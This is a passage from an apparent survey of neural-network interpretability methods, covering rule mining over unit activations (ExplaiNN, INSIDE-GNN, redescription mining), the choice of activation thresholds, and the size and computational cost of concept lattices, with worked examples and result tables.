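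The supplement to *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules* gives an example with 100 inputs. Unit A is active on 40 of them, B on 35, C on 33 and D on 35. B and C are both active on 30 of A's 40 inputs, which suggests the rule A → B, C. The table gives the length of each part of the message in bits.

| Part of the message | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| inputs that activate A | 93.5 | 93.5 |
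| which of these the rule holds for | – | 29.7 |
| B's activations, or those left over | 89.8 | 26.2 |
| C's activations, or those left over | 87.9 | 17.3 |
| inputs that activate D | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| how many activations each unit has | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| the rule itself | – | 13.1 |
| total | 375.9 | 284.4 |

The rule takes 13.1 bits to describe and saves 104.6, so it is worth including. Adding A → B as well is not, because it would take at least 29 bits and could save at most the 26.2 bits used for B's leftover activations.

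The code also rejects rules that have high confidence only because their right side is common. Suppose a unit E is active on 90 of the 100 inputs, including 36 of A's 40. Listing E's inputs takes 44 bits. With the rule A → E, it takes 16 bits for the 36 inputs and 96 for the other 54, because a list of about half the inputs takes the most bits. But the code would reject A → E even if E were active on all 40 of A's inputs, since the remaining 50 would still take 96 bits. It can therefore miss exact rules about units that are active most of the time.

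### At least some of these units

One missing activation breaks an ordinary rule, so ExplaiNN relaxes both sides. A rule can apply when a minimum number of the units on its left are active, and hold when a minimum number of those on its right are. Where a rule holds only approximately, the message includes corrections, which add bits. ExplaiNN tries different minimums and keeps those that give the shortest message. In the earlier example of seven monkey cells that fail independently, all seven respond together on only 21 per cent of viewings, but at least five respond on 85 per cent.

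If the number on the left is one, that side means "any of these". Class labels need this option because each image has only one label, so no image could satisfy "pug and Pekinese". Rules with labels on the left go in the opposite direction to the network's calculation. They describe which units are usually active for a class, and those units may be just as active for other classes.

Trying every possible set of rules is out of the question, so ExplaiNN builds one greedily:

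1. For each unit that could go on the right, it ranks the candidates for the left side by confidence and drops those below a chosen minimum. It tries the first candidate alone, then the first two together, and so on, and adds the version that shortens the message most, if any does.
2. It then looks for pairs of rules with similar left sides and tries merging them. The merged rule has all the units from both right sides. Its left side contains either everything from both rules or only what they share. ExplaiNN makes the merges that save the most bits and repeats this step until no merge saves any.

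For example, "pug → u1" and "pug → u2" can be merged into "pug → u1, u2". Each step makes the change with the biggest immediate saving, which doesn't guarantee the best overall set of rules.

ExplaiNN grew out of a method called Grab, which uses the same principle but has no "any of these" rules. *more than the sum of its parts* (Fischer, 2022) reports that Grab found the rule "support → vector, machine, svm" in abstracts from a data-mining conference, but put all four words in one group with no condition when run on abstracts from a machine-learning journal. Data miners also use "support" for the frequency of a pattern, so the word often appears in their abstracts without the other three. Other methods returned thousands or even millions of rules from similar kinds of tables.

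### What ExplaiNN found in image classifiers

Fischer and colleagues first hid known rules in artificial tables with 10,000 rows. ExplaiNN recovered them with high precision and recall and without redundant rules, even when there was almost as much noise as signal. The test favored ExplaiNN, because the hidden rules had the form it looks for and the noise was random, whereas errors in a real network may follow patterns.

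In a small classifier of handwritten digits, each position in a filter's output had its own column. Rules for one filter linked groups of positions to several digits at once, such as positions in the top stroke shared by 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Averaging the filter's activations for each digit did not reveal these links.

Fischer and colleagues then turned to VGG-S, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and found between a few hundred and 3,000 rules for each pair of layers. One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units in the last hidden layer. To find out what the units stood for, they generated images that activated them strongly. An image for all five units together showed the characteristic face of these breeds, but images for the individual units were hard to interpret.

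A search through single columns would miss this sort of concept. However, the images were judged by eye, and according to the supplement, larger groups of units generally gave sharper and more interesting images. Generating images for random groups of five units would show how much of the clarity comes from the rule. This matters because Szegedy and colleagues found that even random combinations of units seemed to have themes.

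Other rules separated huskies from malamutes, two breeds that look alike. Images generated from the units linked to both breeds showed shared features, such as black-and-white fur. Images from units linked only to huskies showed a sharper head with more pointed ears, while those from units linked only to malamutes showed fluffier fur. For Great Danes, ExplaiNN found three groups of units, each for a different type of coat. A single image generated for the whole class was unreadable, probably because it mixed all three. Some rules were less expected, such as one linking jackfruits to squirrel monkeys, whose heads, seen from above, look rather like the fruit.

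Fischer and colleagues followed groups of units back through the network by using the right side of one rule as the left side of the next. The chain for "totem pole" led from the label to two groups of units whose images resembled carved animals, and then to filters that responded to the vertical pole or the roof-like structure at the top. A chain for several dog breeds led to side views of animals, with paws at the bottom and dog faces and clouds at the top. Fischer and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs showed dogs from the side.

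A chain of rules can be weaker than each of the rules in it, as the table of five units shows. A unit in one layer can also be active at the same time as a unit in the next layer without contributing to that unit's activation.

Fischer and colleagues also compared VGG-S with a version further trained on 102 kinds of flower. Images generated for the same groups of units were almost identical in the two networks, apart from stronger colours after the extra training. Some still contained eyes or beaks. The network seems to have learned flowers mostly by connecting existing features to new labels.

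Researchers tested whether VGG-S relied on the units in the rules by setting the weights from those units to the class's output to zero. Accuracy on the class dropped, in most cases to zero, and the network often predicted a similar class instead, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell or "monastery" for a palace. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights to that output reduced accuracy far less for every class.

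The units clearly contribute to the classes in their rules. But accuracy can fall to zero after a modest drop in a class's score, because a barbell image is misclassified once its barbell score falls below its dumbbell score. Cutting random weights is also an easy comparison to beat, as random filters were in Meynen and colleagues' experiment. Cutting the weights that contribute most to the class's score on average would be a harder test.

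### Surprising activity in molecules

A rule can also be chosen because it is unexpected, given the rules already chosen. *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, applies this idea to graph networks. The input to these networks is a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each unit has a separate activation for every atom. Each layer combines an atom's activations with those of its neighbours, so an atom's activations in the third layer depend on everything within three bonds of it.

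The activation table therefore has a row for each atom. Rules have units on the left and the network's answer for the whole molecule on the right. A molecule activates a rule if at least one of its atoms activates all the rule's units.

The method, INSIDE-GNN, starts with a background model that gives each cell of the table a probability of containing a cross. At first, these probabilities reflect only how active each unit and each atom is overall. A cross with probability p contributes −log₂ p bits, so less likely crosses contribute more. To score a rule, INSIDE-GNN takes each molecule that supports it and adds up the bits for the rule's units at the atom where their total is highest. It then sums these totals over the molecules and divides by 1 plus 0.6 times the number of units, which favours short rules.

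Suppose 50 molecules activate two units whose probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8. Each molecule contributes 1 + 3 = 4 bits, and the score is 200 / 2.2, or about 91. If all 50 also activate a third unit with probability 1/2, adding it raises the total to 250 bits but lowers the score to 250 / 2.8, or about 89. If the third unit's probability were 1/4 instead, adding it would raise the score to about 107, so it would be worth including.

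INSIDE-GNN subtracts a rule's score on molecules that received the other answer from its score on those that received the answer being explained, which favours rules that distinguish the network's two possible answers. It chooses the rule with the largest difference and sets the probability of every cross that the rule explains to 1. Those crosses then contribute zero bits, so a near copy of the rule scores almost nothing. The search continues until it has ten rules for each layer and answer, or until no remaining rule scores at least 10.

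This pushes later rules towards activity that earlier ones have not explained, although the set need not cover every molecule. To check coverage, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted how many atoms in each molecule activated each rule, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these counts. With 20 to 60 rules per network, the tree agreed with the network on 86 to 98 per cent of molecules across six datasets. Agreement was 96 per cent for one set of molecules tested for activity against HIV, but four fifths of those molecules belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have scored about 80 per cent. The tree also used the counts, which aren't part of the rules, and some rules that barely distinguished the classes became useful when combined with the number of atoms that activated them.

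One dataset consisted of artificial graphs that contained either a ring of five points or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. A rule with six units covered 474 graphs that the network classified as houses and only 16 that it classified as rings. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues then searched for a description of the points that activated the rule. The best one was almost perfect: "has two neighbours, is not in a triangle, but has a neighbour that is". This fits the bottom corners of a house, so the units respond to that part of it.

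The network had to predict which of 4,337 real molecules cause genetic mutations. The fragments that best matched its rules included a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, a nitrogen with two oxygens, and a group of six carbon atoms. Chemists know all three as parts of larger structures that make molecules mutagenic. This is encouraging, since nobody had given the network a list of such structures. But the fragments are small, and six connected carbon atoms also occur in many harmless molecules. Some redundancy also remained, since several rules matched the same fragment. INSIDE-GNN searches each layer separately, and finding a rule in one layer doesn't make a similar rule in the next layer less surprising.

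Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also deleted the part of each graph that activated a rule. This changed the network's answer much more often than deleting the parts selected by four other explanation methods. The comparison favored their method, because they chose the rule whose deletion had the largest effect. When they instead kept only the part each method selected, GNNExplainer preserved the network's answers better than their method on all five real datasets. The parts their rules selected often included something the answer depended on, but not everything it needed.

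### Two descriptions of the same inputs

Someone still has to work out what the units in a rule stand for, as Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues did in a second search. Redescription mining combines the two steps. It looks for two descriptions in different vocabularies that pick out nearly the same inputs, for example one in terms of activations and one in terms of medical test results. Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025), in *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, measure the match with the Jaccard index:

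J = inputs that fit both descriptions / inputs that fit at least one

Their method divides a unit's range of activations into intervals and trains a decision tree to predict the interval from the other vocabulary. Each branch of the tree is a candidate description. The method keeps pairs with a high enough Jaccard index and can extend them to a third or fourth vocabulary, such as the units of other networks. Descriptions can contain "and", "or" and "not".

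One of their networks predicts how far dementia has progressed. In one redescription, two units have activations in certain ranges when a patient scores between 4 and 10 on a clinical dementia scale. Among 275 patients, 24 fitted both descriptions, with a Jaccard index of 0.86. Among the patients used to train the network, the index was 0.75, and 63 of the 67 who fitted both descriptions had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The two units together therefore seem to track fairly advanced dementia.

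To test whether a match could be due to chance, Mihelčić and colleagues assume that the two descriptions are unrelated. If they fit shares p₁ and p₂ of the inputs, an input fits both with probability p₁p₂. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least the observed overlap s among n inputs:

p = Σ C(n, k) (p₁p₂)ᵏ (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = s to n

In the dementia example, chance would give an overlap of about two and a half patients, so 24 is far more than chance would explain. The test is less reliable for weaker matches, because the formula is meant for a pair of descriptions chosen in advance, and the method trains trees to produce overlap and tries a huge number of candidates. With a limit of 0.01, about 10,000 out of a million unrelated pairs would pass.

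A comparison with untrained networks avoids this problem, because the same search is applied to both. Mihelčić and colleagues matched units between ten pairs of trained networks and ten pairs with random weights, requiring a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. On all three datasets they tried, they could describe significantly more units in the trained pairs.

Redescriptions can also show that networks distribute the same task differently across their units. In a comparison of three classifiers of handwritten digits, one unit in the first network had an activation above 0.4 on almost exactly the images that matched a combination of five units in the second and a more complicated combination in the third. The Jaccard index was 0.95 on the training images, and 6,382 of the 6,384 images that fitted all three descriptions showed the digit 1. Some match was expected, since the activations came from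 the layer just before the output and each network had to recognise a 1 somehow, but the redescription also shows that one network needs only one unit to do this.

A description in words can still mislead. Mihelčić and colleagues used the language model BERT to sort news articles, and certain units in it matched articles containing "aspx", "wednesday" and "target". All 856 training articles that fitted both the unit and word descriptions were about business, and Mihelčić and colleagues consider the words a reasonable fit for that topic. But web addresses can end in "aspx", and "target" is also part of the code for links. The units may be responding to leftover web code that happens to be common in business stories.

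The method finds descriptions for most units, but the set it produces is large. It returned 100,043 redescriptions for the 768 units of the three classifiers trained on digits. An older redescription method returned only 500, but it described 18 units individually, while the new one described 681. Grouping the results by unit makes them easier to search, and filters help in some cases. On the dementia data, requiring a good match on the training patients and a clear link to one diagnosis reduced 295 redescriptions to four, but a similar filter on the digits left 11,365. Many redescriptions also include conditions that allow almost any activation and so reveal little about the unit.

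Mihelčić and colleagues added a selection step to choose rules that could stand in for a network. It favours redescriptions that apply to inputs not yet covered, have closely matching descriptions and agree with the network's predictions. The rules' fidelity was 97.7 per cent for a network that classifies breast tumours, compared with 89.8 per cent for the best existing rule-extraction methods they tested. For the dementia network, it was 48 per cent at best, compared with 56 per cent for the leading method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

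### Where the scores disagree

The three methods would treat many of the same patterns differently. Suppose a unit is active on all 100 photographs of huskies in a collection of 100,000, and also on 900 photographs of other animals with black-and-white fur. The rule "husky → unit" has no exceptions and would shorten ExplaiNN's message by about 670 bits, minus the small number of bits needed to describe the rule. The redescription pairing "husky" with "unit active" has a Jaccard index of only 0.1, so Mihelčić and colleagues' method would discard it. That method could find a redescription of the unit if the other vocabulary included fur colour, but not if it contained only breeds.

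ExplaiNN handles rare patterns best. If two units are active on the same 20 of 100,000 inputs and on no others, a rule linking them saves about 270 bits, because the second unit's inputs don't have to be listed separately. INSIDE-GNN adds up surprise over all the molecules that support a rule and keeps at most ten rules per layer and answer, so a fragment found in 20 molecules competes with fragments found in hundreds.

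INSIDE-GNN also gives a low score to activity that is equally common for both classes, even if the network depends on it. A ring of carbon atoms might matter only when a particular group is attached to it. The units for the ring would be active in both harmless and mutagenic molecules, and a rule containing only those units would score close to zero. ExplaiNN could still link them to units in the next layer, because its rules between hidden layers don't involve the classes.

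## Where should the line between active and inactive be drawn?

The concepts and rules in a table of crosses depend on how large an activation has to be to count as a cross. Suppose the three units in the table of four images had these activations:

| | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey face | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| monkey hand | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| human face | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| spider | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

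A threshold of 0.4 gives the original table and its six concepts. Other thresholds group the images differently:

| Threshold | Groups that form concepts, apart from "all four" and "none" |
|---|---|
| 0 | primates; all but the human face; monkeys; monkey face and spider; monkey face |
| 0.15 | primates; all but the human face; monkeys; spider |
| 0.25 | faces; all but the human face; monkey face; spider |
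| 0.4 | faces; monkeys; monkey face; spider |
| 0.65 | monkey face; monkey hand; spider |

"Face" exists only if the threshold is at least 0.2 and below 0.5. "Monkey" is the group that activates both n1 and n2 at low thresholds, then disappears because no combination of units picks it out, and returns at 0.3 as the group that activates n2 alone. With a threshold of zero, a stray activation of 0.1 puts the monkey face in a group with the spider. The number of concepts is always five or six, so counting them would not reveal any of this.

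### Zero, rank and rarity

The usual threshold for ReLU units is zero. Fischer and colleagues use it for image classifiers, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count every non-zero activation in their graph networks as active. With this threshold, the density of the table depends on the layer. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Pulkit Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) found that about 88 per cent of the outputs in the first layer of an image classifier were above zero, but only 28 per cent in the fifth. A table built from the first layer would be even denser than the half-full random tables that produced so many concepts.

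Another option is to give crosses to the k most active units for each input, as Li and colleagues did with image patches. The table extends their test on indoor scenes to other values of k and gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent. With all the activations, the accuracy is 65.2 per cent.

| Units kept per patch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with their activations | 50.1 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
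| as crosses | 54.3 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.3 |

More units preserve more information, but the number of possible itemsets grows exponentially with the number of crosses in a row, so Li and colleagues had a reason to keep k small.

The top-k rule gives every input the same number of crosses, even an input that barely activates anything, so one input's set of active units can't contain another's unless the two sets are identical. This would have hidden the main finding from the monkey recordings, that some monkey faces activated the cells for more general faces as well as several others.

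A unit can also lose its cross because other units became more active, even if its own activation stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference and studied it in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features. In a network with a top-k rule, the best match they found was a single unit for 12 of 15 concepts. With ReLU, it was a combination of units for 13 of the 15. A top-k unit can match a concept on its own partly because its column also reflects how active other units are, which makes the column harder to interpret as a fact about one unit.

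Network dissection, covered in a later section, sets a high threshold for each unit so that only a small, fixed share of the unit's activations exceed it. This makes units with very different ranges comparable. But if every column has the same number of crosses, one unit's inputs can't be a proper subset of another's, so a unit for dogs could never appear below a unit for animals in the lattice. An implication between two single units could hold only if their columns were identical.

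### Choosing the threshold by Bayesian inference

Endres and Földiák had no natural zero to use. Brain cells fire in spikes, and the pictures followed one another without a gap, so it was unclear which spikes belonged to which picture. They counted the spikes in a time window and looked for the boundary that made the count most informative about the picture. In the notation of the 2010 paper by Endres and colleagues, with z for the number of spikes and Z₀ for the boundary, the model is:

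P(picture l | z) = pₗ if z ≤ Z₀, and qₗ if z > Z₀

The p's and q's are two lists of probabilities, one for weak responses and one for strong responses. A boundary is useful if the lists differ, because knowing which side a response falls on helps identify the picture. The method weights all boundaries and time windows by how well they explain the recordings, and calculates the probability that a response is on the strong side. If that probability is above 0.5, the method marks the response with a cross.

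Suppose a cell fires at most once for some pictures and at least four times for others. Boundaries of 1, 2 and 3 spikes separate these responses equally well. If these three boundaries carry nearly all the weight, a new response of two spikes has a probability of about 1/3 of being strong, because it is above only one of them, and it gets no cross. A response of three spikes is above two of them, so its probability is about 2/3 and it gets a cross.

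Endres and Földiák used the same calculation to decide which cells to leave out. They compared the model with one that has no boundary, in which the spikes contain no information about the pictures. They dropped a cell if this second model had a probability above one in a million, or if the timing of the response was too uncertain. They used only two levels because, with such short time windows, a response usually contains no more than one bit of information about which picture was shown.

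Endres and Földiák also tried a stricter threshold, raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7, which would remove the cross for the three-spike response in the example. The face hierarchy still appeared, which is reassuring about noise near the threshold. How demanding the test was depends on how many responses had probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7, which they don't report. If most were close to 0 or 1, the change would have removed few crosses.

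Their method uses only the identity of each picture, so it can't be biased towards a human category such as "face". Some of the studies in earlier sections instead chose the threshold that best separates faces from everything else. That fits the column to the concept, so the match has to be checked on new inputs.

### Keeping several levels

Formal concept analysis can also handle numbers without reducing them to a single yes or no. Conceptual scaling replaces each numerical column with several columns of crosses, and the analyst chooses what they mean. An ordinal scale has one column for each of several thresholds. With thresholds of 0.15 and 0.4, unit n1 gets these two:

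| | n1 above 0.15 | n1 above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| monkey face | × | × |
| monkey hand | × | |
| human face | × | × |
| spider | | |

The first column marks the primates and the second marks the faces, so the lattice now contains "primate" with "face" below it. Scaling n2 and n3 in the same way gives a lattice with eight concepts. These include every concept that either threshold produces alone, because adding columns never removes a group of inputs from the lattice.

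Using several thresholds per unit makes the table larger and can make the lattice much larger. Sixteen units with one threshold each can produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different rows, while three thresholds each can produce 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion. Rule mining also returns rules that are true by construction, such as "n1 above 0.4 → n1 above 0.15", which the analyst has to filter out.

Endres and colleagues checked the face hierarchy by giving each cell three columns on an ordinal scale, for probabilities above 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 that its response was strong. These thresholds are close together, so the check shows that the hierarchy does not depend on borderline responses, but it provides less information about differences among clearly strong responses.

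The second set of columns that Hirth and Hanika use for inactivity is another simple scale, with a single threshold.

### Four activation functions

Hirth and Hanika tested how much of a network's behaviour remains after its activations are thresholded. They trained versions of one fruit classifier with 16 to 512 units in the last hidden layer and four activation functions, ten networks for each combination. Besides ReLU and tanh, they used a linear function, which passes the sum on unchanged, and Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative sums. The table gives the average fidelity, in per cent, of the same binary nearest-neighbour classifier as before, with a threshold of zero.

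| Units | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.3 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| ReLU | 79.9 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| Swish | 77.1 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 86.7 |
| Linear | 55.5 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 81.5 |

With the real values, fidelity was above 98 per cent in every case, so binarising caused nearly all the loss. Hirth and Hanika also tried thresholds based on means, medians, separate medians for each unit and the estimated shape of the distribution, but zero consistently gave the highest fidelity.

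They recommend tanh or other symmetric functions. Symmetry alone can't explain tanh's results, because the linear units were just as symmetric, with half of their activations on each side of zero, and did worst. Tanh also flattens out, pushing large sums towards −1 or 1. Once most activations are near one of these two values, the sign contains most of the information. A linear unit can output 0.1 or 10, and both count as active. Tanh can lower accuracy, though. The 16-unit tanh networks classified 90.5 per cent of the fruits correctly, compared with 93.7 per cent for ReLU.

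### The ImageNet networks

The same procedure gave very different results on the twenty-four ImageNet classifiers:

| Network | Activation function | Average activation | Fidelity, real values | Fidelity, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.68 | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 1.15 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 94.08 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Swish | 0.07 | 0.944 | 0.758 |
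| EfficientNetB7 | Swish | −0.04 | 0.985 | 0.957 |

Twelve of the sixteen networks with ReLU scored below 0.04. Hirth and Hanika attribute this to ReLU activations never being negative, which makes it hard to give the columns for inactivity a useful meaning. But the fruit classifiers with ReLU had the same limitation and kept 80 to 90 per cent fidelity. They also did about as well as the ones with Swish, so the activation function alone can't explain the gap between ResNet152V2 and EfficientNetB7.

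Averaging is a likely cause. In most of these networks, the last hidden layer contains the average of each filter's output over all positions in the image, often 49 of them. With ReLU, the average is zero only if the filter is inactive at every position. If a filter had a 90 per cent chance of being inactive at each position, independently of the others, its average would be zero in only about 0.6 per cent of images. Real positions are not independent, but a threshold of zero will still put crosses almost everywhere. VGG16 doesn't average before its last hidden layer, so its units can be truly inactive. The EfficientNets do average, but Swish gives weakly driven units slightly negative outputs, so their averages can fall on either side of zero.

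A table full of crosses would produce just the scores that Hirth and Hanika found. For a given class, let p be the number of units with positive weights, and A the number of those that are active on the image. The image's row and the class's row then agree on

2A − p + (number of inactive units)

units. If every unit is active, A equals p and the two rows agree on p units. The class with the most positive weights therefore wins for every image. A classifier that always gives the same answer among 1,000 classes has a fidelity of about 0.001, in line with the scores near zero.

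### Is binarising to blame?

If averaging is the cause, the problem in these networks is the position of the threshold. Let m be the list of each unit's average activation over all images. The network's score for a class can be rewritten as

a·w + b = (a − m)·w + (m·w + b)

The second part is the same for every image. Images differ in whether each unit is above or below its own average, so that average would be a more sensible threshold. Using it didn't help in the fruit classifiers, but their units were already inactive about half the time. The published ImageNet scores all use a threshold of zero, so this remains to be tested there.

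VGG16 probably has a different problem. Its crosses can vary from image to image, but the test compares them only with the signs of the weights, so a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 0.1. An inactive unit also counts as a match for a negative weight, although it adds nothing to the network's score.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik avoided this comparison by training a new classifier on the crosses. They set every ReLU activation above zero to 1 and measured how well the classifier recognised 20 kinds of object. Their measure was mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right photographs are ranked first. For the last hidden layer, the score fell only from 74.1 to 73.7. Their network also had no averaging at that point, so the result suggests that much of VGG16's loss comes from the comparison with the weights. This is not conclusive, because telling 20 classes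 apart takes less information than telling 1,000 apart.

Concept lattices and association rules built from activations alone don't use the weights, so a poor match with the weights doesn't harm them, but misplaced thresholds do. If a threshold gives a unit a cross in every row, that unit belongs to the intent of every concept, and every rule that predicts it has a confidence of 1 and a lift of 1.

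### What the crosses leave out

Binarising the activations lowered the score of Agrawal, Girshick and Malik's classifier more in the convolutional layers, from 65.6 to 60.8 in the fifth layer and from 25.1 to 17.7 in the first. Nearly all outputs in the first layer were above zero, so a cross carried little information. In such layers, much of the information is in the strength of the activations.

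Crosses also can't show units cancelling each other out. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds u1's activation, subtracts u2's and applies ReLU. If both activations are 5, the result is 0 and the unit is inactive. If they are 5 and 1, the result is 4 and the unit is active. Both inputs have the same crosses for u1 and u2, so no rule based on these two columns can predict whether the next unit is active. If the activations cancel on half of the inputs that activate both u1 and u2, the rule {u1, u2} → next unit has a confidence of 1/2, even though the two activations exactly determine the next unit's.

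Extra levels help only to a limited extent. A column for "u2 above 3" would separate these two inputs, but the relevant quantity is the difference between the units. Activations of 9 and 9 cancel, as do 5 and 5, but 9 and 5 do not. An ordinal scale can approximate "u1 is more active than u2" only with many thresholds on both units, whereas a probe can subtract one activation from the other and needs only one comparison.

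## How many units and inputs can these methods handle?

Formal concept analysis can produce an unmanageable number of concepts even from a few dozen units. In the worst case described earlier, where each input activates all the units but one and no two inputs miss the same unit, n units and n inputs give 2ⁿ concepts. With 32 units and 32 inputs, that is about 4.3 billion.

For example, 30 of the inputs activate both n1 and n2. Each of the other 30 units is inactive on one of these inputs, so n1 and n2 are the only units active on all 30 inputs. The same argument works for every other set of units, so every set is the intent of a concept.

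Mathematicians call this pattern a contranominal scale. Dürrschnabel, Koyda and Stumme (2021) explain in *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales* that the size of a lattice depends heavily on how many of these patterns the table contains. Finding the largest one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every table. Counting a table's concepts is hard too. Balchin and Spitz (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis and Homotopical Combinatorics*, cite a proof that a fast general method for counting them would settle whether P equals NP.

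However, if a table with 1,000 units contains no contranominal scale of four inputs and four units, it has at most about 167 million concepts, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Why sparse activity helps

Every concept, except possibly the one at the bottom of the lattice, has at least one input that activates all the units in the concept's intent. The intent is therefore a subset of that input's active units. An input with k active units has 2ᵏ such subsets, so a table with N inputs and at most k active units per input has at most N × 2ᵏ + 1 concepts. For 100,000 inputs with ten active units each, the limit is about 102 million. With 100 active units each, it is too high to be useful.

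If k stays fixed, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Similarly, *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) states that running time is exponential in the worst case but linear if the number of attributes per object is bounded.

### The fruit networks again

Hirth and Hanika give the lattice sizes for their five fruit classifiers, which have 16 or 32 units in the last hidden layer. The table compares these sizes with the maximum number of concepts possible for that many units, and with a rough estimate for a table of 131 rows, one per fruit, filled in by coin flips.

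| Units | Does inactivity count as an attribute? | Concepts in the fruit networks | Limit | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | no | 5,200 to 6,573 | 65,536 | 6,400 |
| 32 | no | 150,884 to 198,152 | 4.3 billion | 185,000 |
| 16 | yes | 126,487 to 134,100 | 43 million | 140,000 |
| 32 | yes | 3,498,829 to 3,803,799 | 1.9 million billion | 4 million |

The limits are higher when inactivity counts, because a concept can then require each unit to be active, require it to be inactive, or ignore it. With 16 units, that allows 3¹⁶ combinations.

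All the lattices are well below their maximum possible size, but they are about as large as lattices built from tables filled in by coin tosses. Hirth and Hanika describe the size of the lattice as an upper bound on the number of concepts a network has learned. This bound must be very loose, since a table with no learned structure would produce a lattice of similar size.

The close match also suggests that each row represented one of the 131 fruits rather than one of the tens of thousands of photographs. A table with a row for every photograph would probably contain many more combinations of active units, and so more concepts.

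### Listing billions of concepts

The fastest programs for listing concepts can now produce billions of them. A formal concept with at least one input and one unit is the same as a maximal biclique in graph theory, so some of the research uses that name instead. In *Maximal Biclique Enumeration with Improved Worst-Case Time Complexity Guarantee*, Wang, Yu and Long (2026) tested their algorithm on 15 tables from websites and databases. Balchin and Spitz turned a problem in pure mathematics into counting the concepts of a small table.

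| Source of the table | Rows and columns | Crosses | Concepts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, a database of publications | 1.95 million × 5.62 million | 12.3 million | 4.9 million | 8 seconds |
| GitHub | 56,519 × 120,867 | 440,237 | 55 million | 52 seconds |
| TV Tropes | 64,415 × 87,678 | 3.2 million | 19.6 billion | 9.2 hours |
| LiveJournal | 3.2 million × 7.5 million | 112 million | more than 75 billion | unfinished after 24 hours |
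| Balchin and Spitz | 109 × 109 | at most 11,881 | 37.8 billion | 2.2 hours |

The number of rows and columns is a poor guide to the number of concepts. The DBLP table is much larger than the GitHub table but has fewer concepts, and its rows average only about six crosses each. The smallest table in the list has almost twice as many concepts as TV Tropes. Balchin and Spitz note that tables of their kind usually consist mostly of crosses, unlike most real data.

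Wang and colleagues' algorithm saves time by detecting parts of the search where each remaining row and column has at most two blanks, then listing the concepts there directly instead of searching further. On the TV Tropes table, this and a matching change to the search order cut the time from almost 24 hours to just over nine. Any algorithm would still need some time to list each of the 19.6 billion concepts.

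An ordinary layer of an image classifier would be harder. Suppose a researcher ran 100,000 photographs through a layer of 2,048 units, and 28 per cent of the table's cells had a cross, the share that Agrawal, Girshick and Malik found in the fifth layer of their classifier. Each row would have about 570 crosses, compared with 50 in the TV Tropes table. Listing every concept would be infeasible unless the same units were nearly always active together.

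### Storing and reading them

Balchin and Spitz could count the concepts on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory because they didn't store them. They started with a parallel version of Close-by-One that prints each concept it finds, and changed it to count without printing. This made the program much faster, and it needs no more memory for a large lattice than for a small one. If each of the 19.6 billion TV Tropes concepts had ten attributes in its intent, at four bytes per attribute, storing the intents alone would take almost 800 gigabytes. One of the older algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested ran out of memory on the TV Tropes table on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

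People reach their limit much sooner than computers. A computer can list the 134,100 concepts of the largest 16-unit lattice almost instantly, but a person reading one concept a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than a year. Hirth and Hanika also see human inspection as the obstacle for their method. Software can take over some of the naming, but it has limits too. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) looked for labels for just 64 units, one at a time, in a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories, and had to use a search that takes shortcuts.

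### Rules between two layers

Rule mining starts from equally many possibilities, because a rule from one layer to another can have any set of units on each side. Two layers of 16 units already allow 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, rules. ExplaiNN looks for the set of rules that best compresses the table, and any collection of these rules could be the answer, so it has even more possibilities.

Fischer and colleagues show that ExplaiNN's greedy search has a worst-case running time proportional to

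n × |J|⁴ × |I|

where n is the number of inputs, |I| the number of units in the layer on the left side of the rules, and |J| the number in the layer on the right. Doubling the size of both layers multiplies this by 32. That is much better than doubling with every added unit, but still forbidding. For two layers of 4,096 units, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ steps per input, or more than 30 years at a billion steps a second.

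In practice, ExplaiNN ran much faster than the worst case. On ordinary hardware, it took minutes for the handwritten digits and the flowers, and up to six hours for ImageNet. The worst case assumes that the algorithm creates a rule for every unit in J and then merges them one pair at a time, but in the actual runs few candidates shortened the message enough to be kept. Fischer and colleagues say the method can handle several thousand units, and they leave whole networks to future work.

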